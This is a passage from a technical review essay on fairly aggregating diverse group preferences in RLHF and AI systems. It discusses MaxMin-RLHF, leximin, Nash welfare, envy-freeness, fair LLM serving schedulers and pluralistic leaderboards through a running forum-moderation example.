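Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, looked for such losers in a small simulation. In it, 60 programmed raters made 971 comparisons between pairs of answers to 20 prompts. Twenty raters favoured concise answers (20 to 35 words), twenty favoured detailed ones (60 to 90 words), and twenty favoured technical, formal ones (40 to 60 words). Preferences were 80 to 85 per cent consistent within each group.

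A single reward function fitted to the pooled comparisons correctly predicted 56.2 per cent of one group's choices and 41.2 and 40.3 per cent of the other two groups'. The researchers then sorted the raters into three clusters and fitted a separate reward function to each. Accuracy rose to 63.5, 68.8 and 73.1 per cent, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

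This is weak evidence about real systems. Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-served group the majority, but all three groups had 20 members. Overall, the pooled function was right only 46.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. When three groups judge the same two answers, at least two must agree, so a well-fitted pooled function should do better than that. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a poor baseline. The researchers fixed the number of clusters at three and did not go on to train a language model, and the clusters only partly matched the true groups. Gopinadh and colleagues describe the study as diagnostic and limited in scope.

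*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on group size. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators and varied their relative sizes. The table shows how often a single reward function predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of users | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
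| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs by the time one group is twice as large as the other.

Averaging can also enter later, when the developer uses the scores to update the model. A common training algorithm judges each answer's score against those of other answers generated at the same time. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours the dominant preferences, because it treats scores from users with different tastes as interchangeable. Their version compares each score with past scores from users with similar preferences, and it learned faster and earned higher rewards in their tests.

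### The limits of a single reward function

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. A reward function fitted to pooled data learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Suppose a group that supplies 10 per cent of the feedback always prefers answer y, and everyone else always prefers z. The fitted function predicts that people prefer y 10 per cent of the time. This prediction is off by 90 percentage points for the small group and by 10 for everyone else.

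The general version concerns the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward function and those of group u's own:

distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D.

Here η is group u's share of the feedback, and D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe an answer. The quantity ε measures how unusual the group is, calculated as how much farther its preferences lie from those of another group, chosen as a reference point, than any other group's do. A model trained on the pooled function must fall short of the group's ideal model by an amount that increases with ε and with 1 − η, so small, unusual groups face the largest guaranteed loss.

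The result is narrower than its name suggests. If three groups are all equally far apart, ε is zero and the theorem does not show that any of them must lose out. When groups conflict, any shared model, including one trained by maximin, must fall short of at least one group's ideal. The theorem is a reason to learn the groups' preferences separately, but it does not establish how to combine them.

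### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Developers often don't know which annotators belong together. MaxMin-RLHF finds the groups by expectation-maximisation, starting with several rough reward functions. It first assigns each annotator to the function that makes her choices most probable. If one function assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 to an annotator's two choices, and another assigns 0.3 and 0.4, the products are 0.56 and 0.12, so she joins the first group. The method then refits each function to its group's comparisons and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The developer must choose the number of groups in advance.

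The model's objective is to

maximise minᵤ Fᵤ(π) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where Fᵤ(π) is the average score that group u's reward function gives to policy π. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model π₀, and β sets its strength. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the model to serve that group alone. Once another group falls behind, the updates switch to that group. All this presupposes that the groups' scores are on comparable scales.

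Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. Eighty per cent of the simulated feedback favoured positive reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. With a single reward function, the model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. With maximin, the reviews were both positive and short. However, the groups barely conflicted, because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment. One policy could therefore suit both, so the test provides little evidence about how maximin performs when one group can gain only if another loses.

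The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and three datasets, each with two groups. Expectation-maximisation sorted every user into the correct group after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged, from each group's point of view, how often the trained model's answers to 50 prompts beat the original model's. Group A is the larger group in the 10:1 mix.

| Training | Dataset 1, A / B | Dataset 2, A / B | Dataset 3, A / B |
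|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward function, 1:1 mix | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward function, 10:1 mix | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Maximin raises group B's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 mix without lowering group A's. The 1:1 mix is a fairer comparison, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the two reward functions from an even mix of users, and group B's gains over that mix are 2 to 8 points. With only 50 prompts, one answer can shift a win rate by about 2 points, so the smaller gains may be chance. The experiment also doesn't show whether the method can still identify a group that supplies only a tenth of the feedback.

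*MPO* (2025) lists unstable training and heavy computation among the drawbacks of MaxMin-RLHF, which learns several reward functions and balances them. The paper proposes a less computationally intensive way to combine models after training.

### What a guarantee costs in data

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, prove guarantees for training one model on feedback from several parties, each a person or a group. They start with an example in which pooling the feedback harms everyone. It has the same form as the earlier case of two equal groups, each of which values its own side's answer at 1, the other side's at 0 and a balanced answer at 0.8. The pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so a single reward function gives all three answers the same score. A model that picks among them at random gives each group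 an average of 0.6. A developer who learns each group's reward function separately can see that the balanced answer would give both groups 0.8.

Their method estimates a reward function for each party and a margin of error around it. It then rates every policy by the lowest welfare consistent with those margins, which avoids relying on answers that the data barely cover. With high probability, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

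C × √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Each of the M parties supplies n comparisons, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Each answer has d features, but all the reward functions depend on the same r combinations of them, with r much smaller than d, so one party's data can help in learning about the others. C measures how well the data cover the best policy's answers, for the party whose data cover them worst.

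The same bound holds for utilitarian welfare (the average), Nash welfare and egalitarian welfare (the minimum), so it gives a developer no statistical reason to prefer one to another. The Nash policy is also approximately Pareto efficient, although that guarantee weakens as the number of parties grows.

The guarantee requires a lot of data because every party must supply n comparisons. Halving the error takes four times as many from each party. If the parties supply different amounts, n is the smallest amount. For example, if everyone on the forum makes 20 comparisons, so that the three groups supply 1,200, 600 and 200, the guarantee is no better than if each group had supplied 200. Better algorithms can reduce the error only so far, because Zhong and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method has an error of at least the order of C√(r/n).

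They also ran a simulation with 24 parties in three equal clusters. Pooled reward functions stayed well short of the best Nash welfare even when each party supplied at least 3,000 comparisons. The shortfall remained when every party's data had equal weight, so a developer can't fix pooling just by balancing the sample.

### Weights that adapt during training

Strict maximin ignores every group except the worst-off at each step. A gentler approach gives every group some weight, and more to those that have been doing badly. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) tested this in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, using federated training, in which groups keep their data private. A central server sends the model's answers to each group, the groups return scores, and the server combines the scores into one reward.

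The adaptive rule keeps a running average hᵍ of each group's past scores and sets its weight in proportion to e^((1 − hᵍ)/0.1). If one group has averaged 0.9 and another 0.7, their weights are about 12 and 88 per cent. When the scores are already similar enough, the server takes a plain average. It measures similarity with a fairness index,

1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²),

which it calculates from the groups' scores on each question and then averages. The index is 1 when all groups have the same score.

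The index can be high even when scores are unequal or low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.985, and scores of 0.1 and 0.1 give a perfect 1. The 2025 evaluation switched to plain averaging at an index of 0.9, a threshold that scores of 0.9 and 0.5 would pass. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) raised the threshold to 0.99 and tested the revised method on three small models, Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

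The table shows results from a task in which the model ranks the options in a survey question from most to least popular. A group's score depends on how many options the model puts in the same position as that group would, and the top places count more. Each cell gives the mean score across groups, the worst-served group's score and the fairness index.

| Groups and model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
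|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma (2025 evaluation) | 0.58 / 0.47 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 0.44 / 0.91 | 0.61 / 0.45 / 0.95 |
| Countries, Gemma (*APPA*) | 0.469 / 0.359 / 0.85 | 0.475 / 0.420 / 0.87 | 0.511 / 0.461 / 0.89 |
| Countries, Llama (*APPA*) | 0.526 / 0.417 / 0.85 | 0.451 / 0.431 / 0.85 | 0.536 / 0.487 / 0.88 |
| Countries, Qwen (*APPA*) | 0.416 / 0.353 / 0.78 | 0.422 / 0.409 / 0.82 | 0.442 / 0.429 / 0.82 |
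| US groups, Gemma (*APPA*) | 0.518 / 0.309 / 0.68 | 0.500 / 0.312 / 0.71 | 0.503 / 0.315 / 0.71 |
| US groups, Llama (*APPA*) | 0.475 / 0.270 / 0.65 | 0.434 / 0.294 / 0.68 | 0.499 / 0.285 / 0.72 |
| US groups, Qwen (*APPA*) | 0.424 / 0.210 / 0.62 | 0.428 / 0.237 / 0.65 | 0.450 / 0.230 / 0.70 |

Training on the minimum lowered average quality most with Llama. On the country rankings, it raised the worst-served country's score by 0.014 compared with averaging, but lowered the mean by 0.075. Adaptive weighting did better on both measures. In *APPA*'s country rankings with Gemma, it raised the worst-served country's score by 28 per cent over averaging and raised the mean.

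The advantage does not hold in every case. In the 2025 evaluation, the worst-served country did best under plain averaging. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the worst group's score under adaptive weighting, but its table shows that 0.61 is the mean and 0.45 the minimum. Among the US groups, training on the minimum gave the worst-served group a higher score than adaptive weighting did, with both Llama and Qwen. Training on the minimum also gave Qwen a higher mean (0.823 against 0.780) on another task, estimating what percentage of a group chose each option.

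Training on the minimum sometimes did poorly even for the worst-served country, which it is meant to help. When Gemma estimated percentages for countries, the worst-served country scored 0.808 under this method, compared with 0.812 under averaging and 0.843 under adaptive weighting. In the country rankings, the score for Llama's worst-served country fell from 0.450 before this stage of training to 0.431 after it.

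One possible reason is that the 2025 evaluation takes the minimum separately for each answer, whereas MaxMin-RLHF compares groups' average scores. In each case in the moderation example, two of the three groups get 0, so the minimum is 0 whatever the moderator does. A system trained on that minimum would learn nothing, although maximin applied to the groups' totals would give each group 3⅓ cases. Poor results from training on the minimum are therefore not always evidence against maximin itself.

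All these scores come from multiple-choice surveys and models with at most three billion parameters. They use a separate model's predictions in place of each group's real answers, and the published tables have no error bars. Every country counts equally, regardless of population, so a country that does badly has unusual opinions but isn't necessarily small.

### Maximin under the name of leximin

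None of the training methods described above implements full leximin. MaxMin-RLHF updates the model for the lowest-scoring group and has no rule for the second-lowest. The federated experiments use either the minimum or adaptive weights. *Projection Optimization* (2025) includes max-min training as a limiting case of a broader method. Zhong and colleagues used the name leximin in an earlier version of their paper for an objective that depends only on the minimum, and they call it egalitarian in the current version.

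Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare belong to one family of formulas, in which a lower exponent gives more priority to the badly off. If leximin ranks one outcome above another, a sufficiently negative exponent does too. In the limit, however, the formula reduces to the welfare of the worst-off group, so it cannot use the welfare of the other groups to break ties.

The difference between maximin and leximin matters when nothing more can be done for the worst-off group. Suppose the forum's rules forbid leaving posts alone in nine of the ten cases, so the group of ten people can win at most one. Maximin ranks 8/1/1 and 1/8/1 equally, while leximin divides the other nine cases equally between the two larger groups. An algorithm that trains only for the worst-off group would keep optimizing for the ten people, who cannot gain, and neglect the other 90.

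Full leximin is possible in principle. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) defines approximate leximin solutions and shows how to find a leximin lottery by solving problems that maximise total utility, which are usually easier. The method is for collective decisions in general. Applying it to a language model would mean solving a series of these problems, each of which could be as demanding as a training run.

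### The objection from numbers

In the moderation example, leximin with a lottery gives the group of ten as many cases as the group of 60. Compared with a 6/3/1 split, each of the 60 loses 2⅔ cases so that each of the ten can gain 2⅓ and each of the 30 can gain a third of a case. Total utility falls from 460 to 333⅓. If the groups had 69, 30 and 1 members, the one-person group would still get its way in a third of all cases. The result also depends on how people divide into groups. If the ten split into two camps of five that want different things, each of the four groups gets 2½ cases, and the original ten get five between them.

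Egalitarians can reply that nobody experiences the total. When each group has 3⅓ cases, all 100 people fare equally well. If a member of the largest group asks for six cases for her group, she has to justify the change to someone who would be left with fewer than 3⅓. She can point out that 59 others would gain too, but their gains do nothing for the person who loses. Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from this egalitarian tradition, citing Amartya Sen's work on social choice for the rule that society should maximise the minimum utility of individuals.

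The reply is most convincing when losing does serious harm. If the disputed posts threaten the ten, sixty people's mild preference for another policy shouldn't outweigh the ten's safety. The reply is much less convincing when every group has about the same at stake, as in the moderation example, where a won case is worth 1 to everybody. Strict maximin would also accept a loss of any size to the better-off for even the smallest gain to the worst-off, as long as the better-off stay above the new minimum. Few people would accept that trade without some limit. In Llama's country rankings, the mean fell by more than five times as much as the minimum rose.

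A designer can guarantee a floor instead of raising the minimum as far as possible. *Projection Optimization* describes a version in which every score must exceed a chosen threshold, and shows that the result approaches maximin as the threshold approaches the highest achievable minimum. In the moderation example, a floor of one case per group rules out 10/0/0 but allows 8/1/1, so the designer still needs a way to divide the remaining cases.

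Nash welfare over persons, which gives the 6/3/1 split, limits the priority given to the worst-off group without a separate floor. A group with almost nothing gets strong priority, but that priority weakens as the group gains. The group of ten is guaranteed one case, and the larger groups get more cases because they have more members. An egalitarian may still object that the group of ten loses in nine cases out of ten.

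This compromise depends on weighting each group by its size. Zhong and colleagues give every party equal weight, which they call a modelling and normative choice. If each group on the forum were one party, their version of Nash welfare would also produce 3⅓ cases for each group. Without weighting by size, switching from maximin to Nash welfare would not answer the objection from numbers.

Other rules fall between Nash welfare and maximin. If groups are weighted by size and the exponent is −1, the moderator would choose the split a/b/c that minimizes 60/a + 30/b + 10/c. Each group's share is then proportional to the square root of its size, which gives about 4.7/3.3/1.9. The group of ten gets nearly twice what it would under a split proportional to size, and the group of sixty still wins more cases than either other group.

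## Do groups receive separate behaviour or live with the same behaviour?

To choose between the rules above, a designer must decide how much one group's gain should count against another's loss. Envy-freeness doesn't require that decision. An allocation is envy-free if no group prefers another group's bundle to its own, so the designer needs only each group's ranking of the bundles, not utilities on a common scale.

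However, the comparison makes sense only if each group receives something separate. Each group can have its own version of a chatbot, but when a forum deletes a post, it deletes it for everyone.

### A version for each group

Suppose the forum replaces its single moderator with personal filters. The 60 no longer see the disputed posts, the 30 see them with a warning label, and the 10 see them unaltered. Each group now gets the treatment it wants on its own screens in all ten cases, and no group would prefer another's filter. The groups no longer have to divide the ten cases among themselves, because giving one group its filter takes nothing away from the others.

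*Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018) applies envy-freeness to systems that assign outcomes, such as advertisements or credit card offers, to individuals. Each person's bundle is the outcome she receives, which may be chosen at random.

An operator that gives everyone their favourite outcome always passes this test. The test is harder to pass when the operator has other aims, such as revenue. For example, Bob's credit card may have a higher annual fee than Alice's. This passes if Bob prefers his card for its rewards, but not if he would rather have hers.

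An operator can sometimes keep more revenue by choosing at random. Suppose a website has two ways of assigning advertisements. Under the more profitable one, Ann values Ben's advertisement 0.1 more than her own. Under the other, she values her own 0.4 more than Ben's. If the website uses the more profitable way 80 per cent of the time, her expected envy is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. If Ben never envies Ann, the mixture is envy-free in expectation, although the more profitable way alone is not.

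Balcan and colleagues offer envy-freeness as an alternative to a 2012 proposal by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, under which a system must treat similar people similarly. That proposal requires someone to specify how similar any two people are for the task at hand, which Balcan and colleagues consider unrealistic. People's utilities are easier to estimate. For advertisements, a person's click rate is a good proxy.

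A developer can check for envy only in a sample of users, and a system that causes no envy in the sample may still cause it among other users. Balcan and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the system, the sample may have to grow exponentially with the number of features that describe a person. If the system mixes a limited number of fairly simple rules, a much smaller sample is enough.

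Envy-freeness works badly when everybody wants the same thing. If a bank can only grant or refuse a loan, and every applicant wants one, the bank must give them all the same chance, whether or not they are likely to repay. Balcan and colleagues call this unreasonable. Envy-freeness is more useful when preferences differ, as they do among groups that want different behaviour from an AI system.

### Auditing recommendations for envy

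*Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) uses the criterion to test systems that recommend films or music. A system passes if no user prefers another user's recommendations to her own by more than a small margin, ε.

Some users are harder to please than others, so a system required to satisfy all users equally may be able to do so only by giving easily pleased users worse recommendations. In a simulation based on the listening histories of about 1,900 users of the music service Last.fm, a penalty for unequal satisfaction lowered total utility by 10 per cent and left 61 per cent of users preferring somebody else's recommendations by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, total utility fell by 5 per cent and 13 per cent of users had a preference that strong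 for somebody else's recommendations. When each user received her own best recommendations, nobody preferred anyone else's. A model had filled in gaps in the users' preferences, so the figures only partly reflect what users reported.

An auditor has to show a user someone else's recommendations to find out whether she would prefer them. In Do and colleagues' procedure, the auditor occasionally replaces a user's recommendation with the one another user would have received in the same situation, and records how she responds. The audit of that user ends once it is clear either that another user's recommendations are better for her or that none are better by more than ε. The auditor also limits the experiment so that the user's average satisfaction stays close to its normal level.

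Comparing every user with every other would take too long on a large service, so Do and colleagues check 41 randomly chosen users against 75 others each, however many users the service has. If the service passes, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that at least nine users in ten would clearly prefer the recommendations of no more than a tenth of the other users to their own.

A developer that offers several versions of a chatbot could audit them in much the same way, by occasionally answering one group's questions with another group's version. The method extends directly to groups only if all members of a group have the same preferences and receive the same version.

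### Sharing a model's computing time

Even if each group has its own version of a model, the groups may share the machines that run those versions. Computing time is close to an ordinary resource, because a processor working on one group's request has less capacity for another's.

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual practice of answering requests in order of arrival, which lets one client delay everyone else by sending thousands of requests. Many companies limit how many requests a client may send per minute, but this wastes capacity when few clients are active. Fair queueing, a method from computer networking, guarantees each of n clients at least 1/n of the capacity and lets busy clients use what others leave idle.

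Counting requests would not divide the capacity fairly. If one client's requests average 2,000 tokens and another's average 200, an equal number of requests gives the first client ten times as many tokens. Sheng and colleagues therefore measure service as

(weight of an input token × input tokens) + (weight of an output token × output tokens).

Output tokens normally have a higher weight because the model must produce them one after another, while it can process input tokens together.

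Sheng and colleagues' scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), records how much service each client has received and gives the next free place to the client with the lowest count. It updates the counts token by token because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. When a client returns after a break, the scheduler raises that client's count so that it can't build up priority while away. Sheng and colleagues prove that the difference in service between two clients with requests waiting stays within a fixed limit, which is at most twice the best achievable limit.

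A client can receive an equal amount of service over time and still face long waits. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, tested a client that stayed within its share alongside one that made heavy demands. Under their own scheduler, the client within its share waited 3.2 seconds for the first token of an answer. It waited 28 times as long under VTC, about a minute and a half, and 66 times as long with no fairness mechanism.

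Bali and colleagues propose a guarantee for each token. A client that stays within its share must receive each token at most δ seconds later than it would if it had 1/N of the machine to itself, whatever the other N − 1 clients do. Setting δ to zero amounts to giving each client a fixed part of the machine, which leaves capacity idle. A larger δ allows more sharing but also longer delays.

This guarantee is a form of proportionality, since it compares what a client receives with what it would get from its own share. VTC's guarantee is closer to envy-freeness because it compares clients with one another. Both depend on how the provider measures service. *Equinox* (2025) points out that equal numbers of tokens can use very different amounts of computing resources, and proposes separate counters for fairness to users and for resource use. No scheduler of this kind affects whose values the answers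 reflect, so a group could receive exactly its share of computing time from a model that always takes another group's side.

### One policy for everyone

When all groups live under the same policy, they all have the same bundle, so no group can prefer another's and every policy passes the test for envy. A moderator is envy-free whether it decides all ten cases in favour of the group of 60 or all ten in favour of the group of ten.

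The absence of envy can mean that a system serves everyone well or that it ignores their differences. In simulations by Do and colleagues, a recommender that could describe users along only one dimension recommended the same popular items to everyone, and there was no envy. With a few more dimensions, it personalised its recommendations, but not very well, and envy appeared. With enough dimensions, it captured people's tastes and envy fell.

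For ordinary goods, an envy-free division is also proportional, but the proof requires the bundles to add up to the whole. Three groups under one policy hold copies of the same bundle, so none envies another, but the copies may not add up to the whole. If the group of 60 wins every case, the group of ten values each copy at 0. The three copies together are then worth 0 to it, while deciding every case itself would be worth 10.

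Conitzer and colleagues conclude that envy is not well defined for shared decisions. In their example, Alice and Bob are a couple who eat dinner together. Alice likes Italian food and Bob likes Indian. If they go to an Indian restaurant, Alice gains nothing by trading places with Bob, since she would still be eating Indian food.

In the moderation example, one could try to restore separate bundles by assigning each case to the group that gets its preferred option. Under 6/3/1, the group of ten would then envy both larger groups. But this works only if no option satisfies two groups. If the group of ten is just as content with a warning label, it also benefits from the three cases decided for the group of 30, and those cases no longer clearly belong to either group's bundle.

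### Three guarantees for shared decisions

Proportionality still makes sense for shared decisions, but decisions that cannot be split do not always satisfy it. It entitles each of two people to half of what they would get by choosing alone. If Alice and Bob share one dinner and each dislikes the other's choice, one of them gets nothing. Conitzer and colleagues therefore define three weaker guarantees for n players and m decisions.

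Proportionality up to one issue (Prop1) means that each player would reach her proportional share if she could change one decision in her favour.

The round robin share comes from a procedure in which the players take turns, each settling one remaining decision however she likes. It is the utility that a player is sure of if she goes last and gains nothing from the others' choices. Let v₁ be the value of her favourite option in the decision that matters most to her, v₂ the value in the next most important, and so on. Her round robin share is

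vₙ + v₂ₙ + … + vₚₙ,

where p is m/n rounded down.

The pessimistic proportional share also gives the player control of p decisions, but these are the ones she cares about least. It is the sum of the p lowest values.

If the three groups are the players and the ten cases are equally important, p is 3, so the round robin share and the pessimistic share are both three cases. Prop1 also requires three, because a group with only two cases would still be below the proportional share of 3⅓ if it won one more. So only the splits 4/3/3, 3/4/3 and 3/3/4 pass, and 6/3/1 fails.

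The guarantees depend heavily on whether the players are groups or individuals. If the 100 people are the players, p is 10/100 rounded down, which is zero, so the round robin share and the pessimistic share are also zero. Prop1 is trivial because winning a single case would give anyone far more than the tenth of a case she is entitled to. Even 10/0/0 therefore meets all three guarantees. With 1,000 cases, each person would have a guarantee of ten, but the same ten cases could satisfy every member of a like-minded group.

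The shares also differ more when some cases matter more than others. Suppose the three groups are the players, and the group of ten assigns a value of 10 to winning each of three cases about threats and 1 to winning each of the other seven. Its proportional share is 37/3, or 12⅓. Its round robin share is the sum of its third, sixth and ninth highest values, 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, and its pessimistic share is 3.

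| Cases the group of ten wins | Utility | Pessimistic share | Prop1 | Round robin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minor cases | 2 | fails | fails | fails |
| Three minor cases | 3 | passes | passes | fails |
| One threat case and two minor ones | 12 | passes | passes | passes |

A moderator can therefore rule against the group in every case about threats and still satisfy Prop1 and the pessimistic share. The round robin share prevents this, because the seven minor cases together are worth only 7, which is less than that share.

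The round robin procedure itself meets all three guarantees, but it can be wasteful. Like a random dictatorship, it never selects a compromise that is nobody's first choice.

Two rules from earlier sections avoid this waste. If a designer first rescales utilities so that everyone's round robin share equals 1, leximin gives every player at least that share, but it guarantees only half of what Prop1 requires. Maximising Nash welfare satisfies Prop1 but guarantees each player only 1/n of her round robin share. Conitzer and colleagues left open whether any method can guarantee Prop1, the round robin share and Pareto efficiency together. If the system may use lotteries, maximising Nash welfare gives every player her full proportional share on average.

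They also asked whether shared decisions have some stricter standard than proportionality that would reduce to envy-freeness for ordinary goods.

### When one group's assistant affects others

Many AI systems fall between these extremes. Each group has its own assistant, but its behaviour also affects other people. Most work on fair division ignores such effects. Endriss describes the usual assumption of "no externalities", under which a person's utility depends only on the goods she receives.

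*Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. In its model, a person may value an item differently depending on who gets it. A sports team can be worse off when a rival signs a good player, and someone can benefit when a relative receives something they both use. The paper uses Velez's (2016) definition of envy, in which one person envies another if she would prefer the whole allocation that results when the two swap bundles and everyone else keeps theirs.

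Suppose the group of 60 has an assistant that posts automated replies on the forum, and the group of 30 has one that summarises discussions. The 30 value the summariser at 5 and the reply-writer at 1, so under the ordinary test they envy no one. But the other group's automated replies make the forum worse for them, which lowers their utility by 6, from 5 to −1. If the groups swapped assistants, the 30 would have a utility of 1, because they would have the reply-writer and the 60 would only be summarising. The 30 therefore count as envious once the test includes the effect of the other group's assistant, although they prefer their own.

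The weaker versions of envy-freeness, which researchers use when items can't be divided, are harder to adapt. For ordinary goods, removing an item from someone's bundle can only reduce other people's envy of that bundle, but with externalities it can increase their envy. If Ann would rather Ben kept one of his items than have it herself, removing that item takes away a reason for her not to swap bundles with him. Aziz and colleagues consider only the items whose removal reduces Ann's envy, and require that removing any one of them eliminate it. They prove that such an allocation always exists for two parties, but not always for three.

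Harm is also a problem for Conitzer and colleagues' approach, because Prop1 is always achievable when every option is worth zero or more to each player but may be impossible when some options have negative values. Aziz and colleagues propose the general fair share, a different standard based on proportionality, and give a fast method for satisfying it up to one item. This standard covers shared decisions with both positive and negative values, so it suits AI systems that can harm some of the people they affect.

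Comparing swaps can miss a serious complaint even when the comparison accounts for externalities. Suppose one of the disputed posts gives a forum member's home address. Her filter can hide the post from her, but she needs it hidden from everyone. Swapping filters with another member would barely change how many people could read it, so she envies nobody. She still has good reason to object to a system that lets members choose their own filter. A moral objection to what an assistant does for other people can work the same way, because the person who objects does not want that assistant for herself.

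### Choosing which models to offer

A group may also object because nobody has the version it wants. Suppose the forum offers only strict filters. The ten who want posts left alone dislike all of them equally, so they don't envy anyone. To explain their objection, they would need to compare their filter with one the forum could offer but doesn't.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that makes this kind of comparison. The paper studies rankings of language models such as LMArena's, which are based on users picking the better of two models' answers to a prompt. LMArena fits a Bradley–Terry model to these choices to give each language model a single score for all users. Someone looking for a suitable model may then try only the top few.

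A set W of k models is locally stable if, for every model a outside the set,

P(a random user prefers a to every model in W) ≤ 1/k.

For example, suppose 60 per cent of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, while the other 40 per cent rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry scores put a, b and c on top. This set is not stable, because 40 per cent of users prefer f to all three, which is above the limit of one-third. Replacing c with f would give everybody their favourite. Nobody could detect this problem from the scores alone. Haghtalab and colleagues construct another population with exactly the same pairwise results in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c.

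Local stability would give small groups little protection if the forum offered only a few filters. Assume that the ten prefer warning labels to removal. With two filters, both could be strict, because the 40 per cent who would rather have labels are less than half. With three, at least one would have to suit some of those 40 people. The ten could not insist on an unfiltered version until the forum offered eleven filters, because their 10 per cent is more than 1/11 but not more than 1/10.

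To build an approximately stable set, Haghtalab and colleagues fill about half the places with models chosen for the whole population. They then fill half of the remaining places with models for users whom the first batch served poorly, and continue in the same way. Each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users poorly served, so the number of those users falls faster than the number of places left. Leaving sampling error aside, the percentage of users who might prefer the same missing model is at most

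8/k + 4/k + 2/k + … = 16/k.

This guarantee is weak for short lists. With 20 places, it would allow 80 per cent of users to prefer some missing model to everything on the list. A full ranking has to pass the test at every length, from the top model alone to the complete list. The best guarantee for that is four times weaker, so it provides no protection until the list has more than 64 models.

The methods did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring models in a dataset of about 140,000 LMArena comparisons and simulated users whose rankings clustered around those for the 20 largest categories of prompt. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, LMArena's method failed the test for the top four and the top five. When they varied somewhat more, it failed for the top five. When they varied widely, it passed, because no large groups of like-minded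 users remained. Both new ranking methods passed at every length in all three settings.

The researchers had to simulate users because their methods choose which pairs of models to show each person, so they couldn't use comparisons that people had already made. The researchers also assume that each user ranks the models the same way whatever she asks, which is doubtful for someone who uses one model for programming and another for poetry. Local stability does not guarantee any group more than one suitable model, however large the group is. The simulated groups differ in the kinds of prompt they write, so the results are better evidence about people with different tasks than about people with conflicting values.

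## Can one group's satisfaction be compared with another's?

In the moderation example, winning a case is worth 1 to every forum member. Suppose it were worth 10 to each of the ten people who want posts left alone and still 1 to everyone else. A case decided for the ten would then add 100 to total utility, against 60 for the largest group, so maximising the total would give the ten every case. Leximin would give them only about half a case, because that would already make them as well off as the others. Both rules depend on how one person's utility compares with another's, which economists have long doubted anyone can know.

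Other criteria need less information. The table shows whether rescaling only one group's utilities can change each criterion's result.

| Criterion | Doubling one group's utilities | Adding a constant to one group's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility | can change | no change |
| Leximin | can change | can change |
| Nash welfare | no change | can change |
| Proportionality | no change | can change |
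| Envy-freeness | no change | no change |
| Pareto efficiency | no change | no change |

Maximising total utility requires that a gain of 1 mean the same for every group. Leximin requires a way to tell which group is worse off. Proportionality and Nash welfare need a zero point for each group, such as winning no cases, but don't require comparing the size of one group's gain with another's. Pareto efficiency and envy-freeness need only each group's own ranking of the options.

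### What behaviour reveals

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses an example to show that each person's unit of utility is arbitrary. If Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka, it is meaningless to say, from their utility functions alone, that her preference is twice as strong as his.

An AI system that learns reward functions from behaviour has the same problem. Suppose it infers that one user gains 3 if a post comes down and another gains 4 if it stays up. Doubling the first user's reward to 6 would make removal the option with the higher total, but she wants the post removed in either case, so her behaviour can't show which figure is right. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that, similarly, in RLHF, when utility is a weighted sum of features, two people whose weights differ only in scale have the same best policies,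 provided there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

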